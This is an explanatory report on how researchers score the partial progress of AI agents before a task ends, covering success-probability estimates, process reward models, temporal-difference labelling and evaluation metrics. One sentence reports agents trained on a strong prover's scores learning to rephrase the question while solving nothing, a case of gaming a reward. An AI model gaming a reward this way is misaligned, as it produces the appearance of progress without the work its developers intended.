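# Judging the partial progress of AI agents during a task

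## What is being measured when an unfinished task is scored?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by acting repeatedly in an environment, such as a computer desktop or a company's database, and reading the result of each action. Agents now take on tasks that require hundreds of actions. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 computer tasks from the XLANG Lab, the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, and the model Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task. Someone usually wants to know how such a run is going long before it ends, such as a user who is waiting, a developer who pays for every step, or an engineer who must determine which actions to reinforce in training. Judging partial progress means assigning a number or a verdict to the unfinished run, before anyone can check the final result.

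An agent moving a company's customer records from an old system to a new one might inspect the old database, write a script, run it, read an error message and repair the script. Its trajectory is the full record of the run, with every observation, piece of written reasoning and action in order. The part that exists after forty steps, for example, is a prefix, and it is the only evidence a mid-task judge has. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions, in practice the model with its current weights. If an engineer saved both databases at step forty and let the agent run to the end, that continuation would be one rollout. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a second rollout from the same point could end differently. The outcome score depends only on the finished job. It is 1 if the new system meets the company's requirements and 0 if it does not.

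A live monitor scoring a prefix of a run cannot tell whether the run is halfway through, because its final length is not yet known. For this reason, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) cuts trajectories after a fixed number of turns. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) plots results against the percentage of steps elapsed, which it calls "trajectory progress". That is a fair way to analyse finished runs, but it measures how much of the run has passed, not the state of the task.

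### Four quantities that share a name

Researchers use "progress" for several other things too, and four of them matter here.

The completed share is the fraction of the task's required conditions that hold at this moment. Suppose the migration has five: every customer is in the new system, no customer appears twice, invoices point to the right customer, staff have the right access, and each customer's payment history is attached. Let $s_t$ be the state of the databases after step $t$, let $m_i(s_t)$ be 1 if condition $i$ holds and 0 if it does not, and let $w_i$ be its weight. Then

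$$c_t = \sum_i w_i \, m_i(s_t), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

With equal weights, meeting four of five conditions gives a score of 0.8. *Tev* (Hu, Pramanick et al., 2026) uses a refined version of this formula to train agents on jobs much like the migration, such as rebuilding a retailer's data warehouse from six months of messy files. Each condition can receive partial credit, but no more than the lowest-scoring condition it depends on. The score falls when the agent destroys finished work. It can also reach its maximum on a run that fails. In one of eight runs on a warehouse task, the agent built everything correctly but never submitted it, so the completed share was 1 and the outcome score was 0.

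The chance of success is the probability that this agent, continuing from this prefix, will finish the task. With $h_t$ for the prefix, $\pi$ for the policy and $Y$ for the outcome score,

$$q_t = P_\pi(Y = 1 \mid h_t).$$

*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) describes $q_t$ as the fraction of runs that succeed when the agent is restarted many times from the same prefix. If 14 of 20 rollouts succeed, $q_t$ is about 0.7. The definition includes the agent's policy, so $q_t$ rises if a better agent takes over the same half-filled database, even though no records have changed. *World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes what a run has already accomplished, which is judged retrospectively and does not depend on who did it, from the chance of success, which is a forecast about a particular agent.

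The distinction is easier to state than to keep. To test their retrospective measure in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, Zhao and colleagues took their labels from the number of steps remaining in an expert's plan, which is formally a forward-looking quantity. They inspected cases by hand and found that the two orderings agreed. In longer and messier tasks they may well come apart. On *OSWorld 2.0* the best agent earned 54.8% of the partial credit but completed only 20.6% of the tasks. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) has a more direct test, on 500 runs of an agent repairing software. The share of relevant files that the agent had touched was a weak predictor of the final result, and carried some information only after step 20. (Touching the right file is a crude stand-in for fixing it, so a better measure of completed work might predict more.)

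The step gain is the change in the chance of success caused by one step:

$$g_t = q_t - q_{t-1}.$$

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) defines progress as the change a step makes to the chance of success, and shows why this can matter more than the chance of success itself. Suppose a search over partial solutions to a maths problem is choosing between a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising position and one that raises it by 0.20 from a weaker position. If the search can keep only the few candidates with the highest chances of success, it will keep the harmful step and discard the helpful one. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to agents, calling the chance of success "promise" and the step gain "progress". In its example, an agent that wants to post a comment must first leave the page to log in, which takes it further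 from the comment box.

The plain subtraction works if the environment always responds to an action in the same way. Both papers assume this, but it isn't always true of real systems. If the migration agent asks the IT department whether a backup exists and the answer is no, $q_t$ drops even though the question was sensible. The strict definition of the step gain (the "advantage" in reinforcement learning) compares the expected chance of success after the chosen action with the expected chance over all the actions the agent might have chosen. Under this definition, a step isn't penalized for revealing bad news.

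A score can also measure whether each step was correct in itself. For *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), human experts labeled 8,509 steps by tool-using agents as correct and useful (+1), neutral or exploratory (0), or wrong or harmful (−1). The neutral label covers reasonable attempts that lead nowhere, such as opening a valid link to a missing page. After an error, every later step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves to something unrelated. Two annotators working separately agreed on 89.1% of steps.

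Xi and colleagues doubt that correctness is a suitable measure for agents at all, because an agent that clicks the wrong button can press "back" and lose almost nothing. Fan and colleagues start from errors that no later step can undo, such as deleting a file or sending an email by mistake. Both kinds of error occur in a migration. The step gain can distinguish a minor error from a serious one, but a correctness score alone cannot, because it labels both a wrong click and a deleted archive −1.

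You usually can't tell from a method's name which quantity it estimates. A process reward model (PRM) is a trained model that scores steps or prefixes instead of finished results. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) use the term for a model of step correctness and note that others use it for a model of the chance of success. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), for example, defines the quality of a step as the probability that the final answer will be right, given everything up to that point.

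### Two runs that pull the measures apart

Suppose two copies of the agent work on the migration separately. All the numbers here are invented.

Run A has met four of the five conditions. But while tidying up, it has just deleted the only export of the payment histories, and the company has already switched off the old system. The deletion cut its chance of success from 0.8 to about 0.05, the chance that a copy turns up somewhere. Run B has not moved any data yet. It has read both database layouts, found the duplicate customers and, in its latest step, discovered that the old system stores dates in two formats, which would have wrecked the import. That discovery raised its chance of success from 0.55 to 0.7.

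| Measure | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Completed share | 0.8 | 0 |
| Chance of success | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| Gain of the latest step | −0.75 | +0.15 |
| Correctness of the latest step | −1 | +1 |
| Outcome score if the run stops now | 0 | 0 |

Run A is ahead if the company must stop tonight and wants to know how much of the new system it has, but Run B is ahead if the company will pay for only one of them to continue. A longer checklist does not remove the conflict. If a sixth condition is added, that the export still exists, Run A drops to 4 out of 6 and Run B rises to 1 out of 6, so A still leads by a wide margin. A weighted checklist counts what is true now and has no natural way to show that a missing item cannot be recovered. If someone then finds a backup of the export, Run A's chance of success returns to about 0.8, while its completed share on the original checklist does not change.

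### What "without ground truth" covers

The phrase means that the judge has no answer key, hidden test or final result at the moment of judgement, though these may have been used earlier. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), for example, predicts how a run will end from the steps taken so far, using a predictor trained on more than 21,000 runs by many different agents, all with known results. On benchmarks that publish a reference solution, EarlyEval also compares the files and function names the agent has touched with those in the solution, so in that mode it uses an answer key while judging. Hu and colleagues also use one, since their score compares the agent's workspace with a hidden correct version after every turn.

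Knowledge of the ending can also affect scores in less obvious ways. In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an agent estimates its percentage of completion as it works, then estimates it again for each step once it knows how the run ended. Only the estimates made during the run are mid-task judgements. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well LLM judges (language models that assess another model's work) can tell whether each step advances or completes a subgoal, but the judge receives the whole finished trajectory at once. The same model would probably be less accurate if it saw only the steps taken so far.

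A few methods use almost no ground truth at any stage. Gadetsky and colleagues train a PRM for mathematics without step labels or checked answers. Their signal is the probability that a language model assigns to "correct" and "incorrect" markers placed after each step. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) derives a step score from the ratio of the probabilities that a trained agent and a reference version of the model give to an action. This requires no training for the particular task, although the reinforcement learning that produced the agent did require a source of rewards.

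Showing that a progress score is accurate requires human labels or a record of how runs ended. Wang and colleagues collected 67,264 human labels, which took more than 5,000 person-hours, to measure how closely LLM judges agree with people.

The table lists what the main families need. Training data for PRMs can come from people, automatic procedures or both, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes the choice as a trade-off between fidelity and scale.

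| Method family | What it needs when built | What it needs when it judges | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM trained on outcomes | Many runs or rollouts with checked results | The prefix | Xi and colleagues |
| PRM trained on step labels | Human verdicts on individual steps | The prefix | The human-annotation branch of *A Survey of Process Reward Models* |
| PRM trained without labels | Unlabelled solutions and a language model | The prefix | Gadetsky and colleagues (mathematics only) |
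| Outcome monitor | Past runs with known results | The prefix, sometimes also a reference solution | Shi and colleagues |
| Progress model from demonstrations | Successful runs, in this case one expert run per task | The prefix and the milestones drawn from the demonstration | Zhao and colleagues |
| Milestone rubric | Written conditions, weights and a check for each | Access to the current state, sometimes a hidden answer key | *OSWorld 2.0*, Hu and colleagues |
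| LLM judge | A prompt, often with written subgoals | The trajectory so far, often with screenshots | Wang and colleagues |
| Agent's own confidence | A prompt that asks for a number, or nothing | The stated number, or the model's token probabilities | Li and colleagues |
| Probability ratio | The trained agent and a reference version of it | Action probabilities from both models | *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* |

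The table omits a technique developers often use to gauge a model's certainty, which is to run the model several times and check whether the answers agree. Li and colleagues point out that this requires finished runs, so it cannot be used partway through one.

### What people do with the scores

The simplest use is reporting partial credit. The tasks built by Wang and colleagues have 9.2 subgoals on average, each depending on earlier ones. An outcome score gives zero both to an agent that fails at the first subgoal and to one that fails at the ninth, but the share of subgoals completed shows the difference. *OSWorld 2.0* also gives partial credit, using about 27 checkpoints per task (which this report calls milestones) that it checks against the final state of the computer.

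Choosing between branches requires predicting how each one will turn out. In the beam search that Xi and colleagues describe, the agent proposes several next actions from each position it is considering, a PRM scores them all, and the agent keeps only the best few for the next round. The chance of success is the natural score here, perhaps with the step gain added, as Setlur and colleagues recommend.

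Deciding whether to stop or correct a run also requires a forecast, but it has to be compared with the likely result of the alternative. A run with a 30% chance of success is worth stopping if a fresh start would succeed 60% of the time, but not if a fresh start would do no better. Shi and colleagues stop runs for a narrower purpose, to make benchmarks cheaper. Once their predictor's confidence is high enough, they end the run and record the predicted result in place of the real one.

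In training, the score becomes part of the reward that shapes the agent's future behaviour. Hu and colleagues give a run 1 for passing plus 0.25 times the share of the task completed by the end, so a passing run always earns more than a failing one. Ma and colleagues reward the difference between the agent's successive hindsight estimates. Taking differences requires scores from step 10 and step 50 of the same run to be on a common scale, which ranking does not require. *Before the Rollout Ends* concludes that its scorer is suitable for comparing prefixes of equal length but not for use as a general process reward model (PRM).

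### Ranking, calibration and false positives

Researchers most often grade a failure predictor by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the fraction of pairs, each made up of one failed run and one successful run, in which the failed run has the higher risk score, with a tie counting as half. Suppose a monitor scores five runs. The two that later fail received 0.9 and 0.4, and the three that succeed received 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The failed run has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

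AUROC depends on which runs are paired for comparison. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues describe an agent that attempted two programming tasks ten times each, succeeding nine times on one and once on the other. A predictor that ignores what happens in each run and assigns every attempt its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.900 over all twenty runs. Its within-task AUROC, which compares only runs of the same task by the same agent, is 0.500.

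AUROC measures only how well scores are ordered, as Raghu and colleagues stress. Dividing the five risk scores above by ten leaves it at 0.83, but a rule such as "call a person when the risk exceeds 0.5" would then never trigger. Such rules need calibration, which is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the prefixes given a 0.7 chance of success should go on to succeed. Calibration is not enough by itself either. If 60% of runs succeed, a predictor that always answers 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5.

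A false positive is an alarm about something that was fine, and the false-positive rate is the share of fine cases that set off an alarm. (When a judge's job is to certify success, a false positive is instead a failed run that it passes.) A given false-positive rate does more harm when real problems are rare. In the human-labelled test set of *SeekJudge* (2026), about 500 of some 5,000 steps are errors. A judge that approved every step would be 90% accurate but catch no errors. A judge that caught 80% of the errors with a false-positive rate of 5% would raise 400 justified alarms and 225 false ones, so more than a third of its alarms would be wrong. Its precision (the share of alarms that are right) would be 0.64, its recall (the share of errors caught) 0.80, and its F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two) 0.71.

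Checking a run repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each check has a 5% false-positive rate and the checks are independent, a healthy run has a 64% chance of setting off at least one false alarm in twenty checks. The true figure would normally be lower, because successive checks on the same run are far from independent, but a developer who wants to interrupt only 5% of healthy runs still has to set the threshold based on the false-positive rate for the whole run.

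## How can the chance of success be estimated from the middle of a run?

The direct way to estimate the chance of success is to restart the agent several times from the same prefix and count how often it finishes the task. If $m$ of $k$ rollouts succeed, the estimate and its standard error are

$$\hat q = \frac{m}{k}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{k}},$$

where $q$ is the true chance of success. This is a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning one based on repeated random trials. With 16 rollouts and a true chance of 0.5, the standard error is 0.125, so a result as low as 0.25 or as high as 0.75 would be nothing strange.

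The step gain is harder to measure precisely because it is the difference between two estimates, and both contribute error. With 16 rollouts before the step and 16 after it, the standard error of the difference is about 0.18. Detecting a step that changes the chance of success by 0.1 would take around 200 rollouts on each side. Labeling a single 30-step run with 16 rollouts from every prefix takes 480 rollouts, or nearly 7,000 further actions if each rollout continues to step 30.

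Running these rollouts for every live run is impractical, so engineers instead use them to produce training data, then train a PRM to predict the result from the prefix alone. This works well in mathematics, where a prefix is only text and easy to copy, adding a line always has the same effect, and a program can compare the final answer with the known one. Setlur and colleagues sample a set of "seed" solutions, then run extra rollouts from each prefix of those solutions. When their sampling budget was small, they got better results from more seed solutions with few rollouts each. With a larger budget, adding rollouts per prefix helped by reducing the noise in each label.

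Some projects use a simpler label, which measures whether the agent can still finish the task rather than how likely it is to finish. For their Monte Carlo baseline, Xi and colleagues follow earlier work on mathematics and label a step 1 if any of 16 rollouts succeeds, and 0 otherwise. A step that leaves the agent with a 0.1 chance of success gets a 1 about four times in five, the same label as a step after which the agent nearly always succeeds.

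It is difficult to restart an agent from the middle of a run. To restart the customer-record migration from step forty, an engineer would need both databases exactly as they were, along with every file, login and scheduled job the agent had touched. If the agent had already emailed the staff, the engineer could not undo their having read the message. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* describes repeated rollouts as infeasible for complex, long tasks, partly because of such irreversible actions. Randomness in a test copy is acceptable, since the chance of success is an average over whatever might happen next. But the copy has to produce surprises about as often as the real system does, and engineers can rarely check whether it does.

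### Pooling whole runs

One way around the problem is never to restart in the middle. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, runs an agent many times from the beginning of each task and pools the runs that happen to pass through the same point. If $G(h,a)$ is the set of runs that share the history $h$ and then take action $a$, the training target is their average final reward:

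$$\hat Q(h,a) = \frac{1}{|G(h,a)|}\sum_{\tau \in G(h,a)} R(\tau).$$

The full formula also allows a discount, which makes later successes count for less. The resulting model is called AgentPRM, but it is a separate project from the model of the same name by Xi and colleagues.

Choudhury tested it in ALFWorld, the household simulation, on tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet within 30 actions. Both the agent and the PRM were versions of a small open model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. In each round of training, the current agent first produced at least 10,000 runs. The PRM then learned to predict the pooled averages, and finally the agent learned to prefer actions that the PRM scored highly. A penalty kept the new agent close to the one that had produced the runs, because the PRM's scores become unreliable for behaviour that was not in its training data.

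On 134 unfamiliar games, the success rate rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8%, then 88.1% over three rounds. It reached 91.0% when the final agent also proposed 16 candidates at every turn and chose the highest-scoring one. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, much larger models of the time, scored 65.7% and 76.1% with the same prompt.

Those numbers show that the score was useful for training, but they are weaker evidence that it was accurate. In another experiment, Choudhury kept the PRM and the starting agent fixed and changed only the situations in which the agent practised, taking half of them from an expert's runs. The peak success rate rose from 73.9% to 82% with the same PRM, so you can't judge the quality of the estimates from the success rate.

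Pooling is also limited because a language model seldom produces exactly the same history twice. Many pools therefore contain a single run, and the "average" is just that run's 1 or 0. The PRM has to generalize from similar prefixes, with no precise label for any one of them. The same problem limited the data when Choudhury tried training the PRM on comparisons between actions, which requires several actions from the same point. There were far fewer such points, and the comparisons gave about the same success rate as predicting the values directly.

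The same paper drops the outcome labels altogether in a second design, InversePRM, which learns from 10,000 demonstrations by an expert agent. Suppose every step earns a small unseen reward for being the kind of thing the expert would do, and let $Q(h,a)$ be the total of such rewards from this step onwards. The reward for one step is then the total from this step minus the total from the next:

$$r(h,a) = Q(h,a) - \gamma\, Q(h',a'),$$

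where $h'$ and $a'$ are the next history and the agent's next action, and $\gamma$ is the discount. The PRM learns to make this difference high on steps from the expert's runs and low on steps from the agent's own. No one has to write a test for success, although the demonstrations carry much the same information, because they come from an expert that completes 91.0% of the games.

The agent succeeded in 82.8% of games after one round and 86.6% after two, compared with 63.4% when it was trained only to imitate the same demonstrations. Choudhury attributes the difference to recovery, because an imitator has never seen what to do after its own mistakes, while InversePRM also trains on the agent's runs. But InversePRM's score is a flawed estimate of the chance of success. It can't be read as a probability, and a sound but unusual approach may score badly because training counts every step by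 the learner as a negative example, including the good ones.

### Learning from the next estimate

Temporal-difference learning gets a target for every prefix out of a single run. It relies on the fact that a good forecast should agree, on average, with the forecast one step later. Training therefore moves the estimate for each prefix towards the estimate for the next one, and moves the last estimate towards the real outcome. With $v_t$ for the estimate after step $t$, $Y$ for the outcome of a run with $T$ steps, and $\eta$ for the size of the adjustment,

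$$v_t \leftarrow v_t + \eta\,(v_{t+1} - v_t) \quad (t<T), \qquad v_T \leftarrow v_T + \eta\,(Y - v_T).$$

In an invented example, an agent bought the right jacket in four steps, so $Y=1$. The estimated chance of success dipped at the third step because the colour name on the page did not match the request. With $\eta = 0.5$, each estimate moves halfway to its target.

| Last step of the prefix | Estimate before | Target | Estimate after |
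|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the jacket | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Open a product page | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Choose colour and size | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Buy | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

So far, only the estimate for the last prefix reflects that the purchase was right. The second estimate has fallen, because its target was the mistakenly low estimate at step three. On the next pass, the third prefix has a target of 0.85, so the effect of the success reaches one step further back. Over thousands of runs, the successes and failures that followed similar prefixes move the estimates towards the true success rates. The engineer doesn't have to copy or restart anything. But most of the targets are themselves estimates, so an error in a late estimate carries over to the estimates for earlier steps.

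Xi and colleagues reduce this problem with generalized advantage estimation, a method that blends the next estimate with evidence from further ahead. In its standard form the target for step $t$ is

$$v_t + \delta_t + \lambda\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots,$$

where $\delta_t$ is the change from one estimate to the next, and at the last step the gap between the estimate and the real outcome. At $\lambda=0$ only the next estimate counts. At $\lambda=1$ the intermediate estimates cancel and every prefix gets the final outcome as its target.

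Xi and colleagues use $\lambda=0.95$, which would give the jacket run targets of 0.938, 0.956, 0.985 and 1. So for short runs, the method comes close to labelling every prefix with the result of its run. In their longest tasks, which allow 20 rounds of interaction, the outcome still has more than a third of the weight in the target for the first prefix. In a 300-step run, which none of their experiments tests, the outcome's direct weight in that target would be practically zero, and the targets for early prefixes would depend almost entirely on a long chain of guesses.

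Their AgentPRM also has an unusual training objective. Besides the error in the chance of success ("promise"), it penalizes the error in the change between neighbouring steps ("progress"):

$$L = \sum_t \tfrac12\,(v_t-\hat q_t)^2 \;+\; \beta\sum_t\big[(v_t-v_{t-1})-(\hat q_t-\hat q_{t-1})\big]^2,$$

where $\hat q_t$ is the target and $\beta$ is 1 in their experiments. Imagine one model that scores two successive prefixes 0.1 too high, and another that scores the earlier one 0.1 too high and the later one 0.1 too low. The promise term treats these models alike. The progress term penalizes only the model with errors in opposite directions, which has misjudged the step between them by 0.2. AgentPRM still produces a single number for each step. The extra term makes the differences between those numbers more trustworthy.

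To train it, Xi and colleagues fine-tuned an agent on 300 expert runs and then collected 16 runs per task. They tested on WebShop (a simulated online shop), BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world) and TextCraft (crafting items by recipe, as in Minecraft). The table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B, another small open model, with the widest beam search they tried, which keeps eight candidate runs and tries eight next actions from each. Scores are average reward for BabyAI and the percentage of tasks completed for the other two.

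| Method | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned agent without search | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
| Search, PRM trained on promise only | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Search, AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

The promise-only PRM assigns each run's reward to every step in that run, so it differs from AgentPRM in more than the progress term. Xi and colleagues also tested removing only that term from AgentPRM, and performance fell with every sampling method they tried.

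Temporal-difference training has a smaller advantage over Monte Carlo labelling. Monte Carlo needed 1.9 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI. When the PRM chose the best of 64 finished runs, temporal-difference training scored 74.0 against Monte Carlo's 72.0 on WebShop, and 94.4 against 93.1 on BabyAI. Each benchmark had only around a hundred test tasks, so these score gaps are small enough to be due to chance. The Monte Carlo labels also recorded only whether there was any success, and counting the successes might have closed the gaps.

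*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, by a second team, followed the same recipe to train a 7-billion-parameter AgentPRM on WebShop, then used it to choose among eight finished runs per task. The chosen runs succeeded on 33 of 100 tasks, where a random choice would average 31 and a perfect one would reach 45. That gain is much smaller than in Xi and colleagues' tests, where choosing among eight finished runs gave 64.5% on WebShop, against 46.0% without search. The two teams used different agents, and the second team's left less room for improvement. Even so, choosing with the PRM added only 2 of the 14 points that a perfect choice would have added.

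### Measuring a step with a different agent

So far, the score has been based on the agent doing the work. Setlur and colleagues argue that, for search and training, it is better to measure how much a step helps a different policy, which they call a prover.

They argue against using the agent's own step gain as a reward for two reasons. First, standard reinforcement learning already compares each action with the average action from the same position, so adding the step gain as a further reward only rescales the update. Second, an agent that almost always fails has a near-zero chance of success before and after nearly every step, so its step gains are also near zero and offer no guidance.

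A much stronger prover can solve the task from almost any point, even after a useless step such as restating the question, so its chance of success barely changes either. In the experiments, agents trained on a strong prover's raw chance of success learned to rephrase the question and solved nothing.

Giving the agent itself $K$ attempts provides a convenient family of provers, one for each value of $K$. If an ideal checker picks a correct answer whenever the attempts include one, the chance of success goes from $q$ to $1-(1-q)^K$. For example, a weak agent might have a 0.05 chance of success after a poor step and a 0.20 chance after a good one.

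| Prover | After the poor step | After the good step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, one attempt | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Best of 4 attempts | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Best of 32 attempts | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.19 |

Four attempts separate the steps best. For a stronger agent, with chances of success of 0.5 and 0.7, the same prover shrinks the difference from 0.20 to 0.05. Whether a prover is good therefore depends on the agent, and a good prover may even be weaker than the agent. Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much one training update improves the agent. The bound rises with the variance of the prover's step gains across the agent's possible actions, and falls if the prover's and the agent's rankings of those actions conflict.

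The experiments used Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH, a collection of competition problems. The score was $Q^\pi + \alpha A^\mu$, the agent's own chance of success plus the step's gain under the prover, weighted by $\alpha$. In beam search for the 2-billion model, best-of-4 was a better prover than best-of-2 or best-of-32. For the 27-billion model, the 9-billion model was a better prover than the 27-billion model itself. In reinforcement learning, the 2-billion model was the best prover for both agents trained, although both soon became stronger than it.

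All of this evidence comes from mathematics, where steps have predictable effects. Choudhury ran a small test with an acting agent, adding to the PRM's targets the step gain of a separate reference policy that solved 65% of ALFWorld games. With only 10,000 runs, training on ordinary targets was unstable, and the agent's success rate fell from 64% to 32% before recovering. With the mixed targets, it rose steadily to 82%. But the reference policy's values came from about 70,000 runs, so some of the benefit may be due to the extra data.

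A prover's score reflects the prover's chance of success, but a user deciding whether to stop a run needs to know the agent's own chance. If the prover is a best-of-4 version of the agent, a step that raises the agent's chance from 0.05 to 0.20 raises the prover's from 0.19 to 0.59. The score can still show which step is better.

### A step score from two versions of one model

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* shows how to score steps without training a PRM. Developers usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results and limits how far the model moves from an earlier version of itself, the reference model. If this training made an action much more probable, that action presumably tended to lead to reward. The paper turns this intuition into a formula for a step score called "progress advantage".

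Consider one position $h$. Let $Q(h,a)$ be the expected future reward after action $a$, counting later penalties, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy maximizes

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid h)\left[Q(h,a)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid h)}\right],$$

with probabilities that add up to 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives

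$$\pi^*(a\mid h)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid h)\,e^{Q(h,a)/\beta}}{Z(h)},$$

where $Z(h)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up. Taking logarithms and rearranging,

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid h)}=Q(h,a)-\beta\log Z(h).$$

Substituting this back into the expression being maximized gives a maximum of $\beta\log Z(h)$, which is the value of the position, $V(h)$. The log-probability ratio therefore equals $Q(h,a)-V(h)$, the step gain in its strict sense, measured by this penalized reward.

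Suppose the migration agent can either back up a table first, with an expected reward of 0.8, or overwrite it immediately, with an expected reward of 0.3. The reference model gives each action a probability of 0.5, and $\beta$ is 0.25. The formula then gives the trained model probabilities of 0.88 for the backup and 0.12 for overwriting. The scores, calculated from the two models' probabilities and $\beta$, are +0.14 for the backup and −0.36 for overwriting. They differ by 0.5, which matches the difference in expected reward even though the expected rewards aren't inputs to the score calculation.

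The environment can be random, because $Q$ averages over everything that might happen after the action. This is an improvement on earlier derivations of this kind, which were meant to recover the reward itself and required predictable environments. The averaging also excludes luck from the score, as in any step gain in the strict sense. The sum of a run's scores therefore measures how well the agent chose its actions, which only partly determines whether it will succeed.

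The proof requires a model that has fully optimized the penalized objective, a reference model that gives every action some probability, and access to that exact reference model. According to the paper, outsiders can hardly check whether a model is fully optimized. Many developers also use a training method that clips large changes in probability instead of applying an explicit penalty. For these methods, the paper shows only that the trained model stays close to the reference, not that its probabilities follow the exponential formula. The reward also has to be relevant to the task. A model trained for good results in general may have learned little about a particular company's refund rules.

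Developers rarely release the reference model, so most of the experiments use the public base model instead. The paper measured the effect of this substitution by training a small agent on two puzzle games with a known reference, then using the score to choose one of 128 runs. In Sokoban, where moves have predictable effects, scoring with the true reference led to a successful run for all 64 starting positions, while the substitute was only 4.1 points better than a random choice. In FrozenLake, where the intended move works 80% of the time, every reference gave a similar improvement but fell far short of a perfect choice, as would be expected from a score that doesn't account for luck.

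On more realistic work, the score was used to choose among eight runs in four benchmarks covering tool use, shopping and customer service. For Qwen3.5-9B, average success was 54.7% with a random choice and 62.1% with the score, while a perfect choice would have given 67.5%. Choosing with a 14-billion-parameter PRM built for reasoning tasks gave 54.9%.

The paper also used the score to tell successful customer-service runs from failed ones. Averaged over four agents, the score's AUROC was 0.781 for airline tasks and 0.671 for retail tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as an LLM judge, had an AUROC of 0.644 for airline tasks and 0.818 for retail tasks.

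These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance. The formula scores single tokens, and these scores can be combined into a score for the whole run in many ways, such as using the average, the lowest score or the last step. The headline results use the best of 25 combinations for each setting, chosen after the results were known. With one fixed combination for each kind of use, the method still ranked first of eight for choosing runs, but it did worse than the LLM judge at predicting success. The airline test has only 50 tasks, and for one agent the 95% interval runs from 0.44 to 0.96.

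The AUROC figures also describe finished runs, but the paper does plot the average score at each step. In airline tasks, the scores of successful and failed runs separate from the start. In retail tasks, they stay close until the very end, where a single action such as processing a return often determines whether the run succeeds. Halfway through a retail run, a user would have learned almost nothing from the score.

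### New tasks and new agents

Every estimate of the chance of success is specific to one policy. Suppose a weak agent reaches a point in the migration where two tables conflict, and recovers one time in five. A PRM trained on its runs will score that point at about 0.2. If a stronger agent that resolves such conflicts nine times in ten reaches the same point, the PRM will still give 0.2, and a rule that stops runs below 0.3 would end a run that was going well. The PRM can also score a point too high, when a new agent lacks a skill that the old one had.

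A score that is too low for every run would cause errors in a stopping rule like this one, but it could still be used to pick the best of several runs. Nearly all of the transfer experiments below test scores for picking the best run, which is easier than deciding when to stop.

The broadest evidence on new tasks comes from *AgentRM*, in which Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld (simulated science experiments). They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 agent explore each task as a tree, ran rollouts from new branches, and passed the average results back to earlier positions. They trained the reward model to predict those averages, then used it to pick the best of five runs by a version of the agent without special training. They did this on nine tasks, six of them new to the reward model.

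The average score rose from 52.7, when the agent always took its most probable action, to 61.5. Among the new tasks, scores rose from 52.1 to 70.6 on BabyAI and from 52 to 80 on a maze game, but fell from 37.7 to 33.3 on a set of planning puzzles.

A reward model seems to transfer to new tasks better than a fine-tuned agent does. Xia and colleagues found that fine-tuning the agent on WebShop alone lowered its ALFWorld score by 34 points, but training only the reward model on WebShop, with the agent unchanged, raised the score by about 6. They suggest that fine-tuning ties an agent to particular sequences of actions, while a reward model learns something more general about what a promising position looks like.

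Another of their tests makes that explanation less certain. When they removed everything the environment had reported back, during both training and use, the average fell only from 61.5 to 61.2. It should have fallen further if the model was tracking the state of the task. The model may have learned mainly which actions good runs tend to contain.

They also tried a trained variant of the log-probability ratio, which reached only 54.7. This variant was trained on the outcomes of 16 runs per task, whereas progress advantage uses the far larger training that produced the agent, so the two results don't contradict each other. But they show that sound algebra doesn't guarantee that the ratio is reliable.

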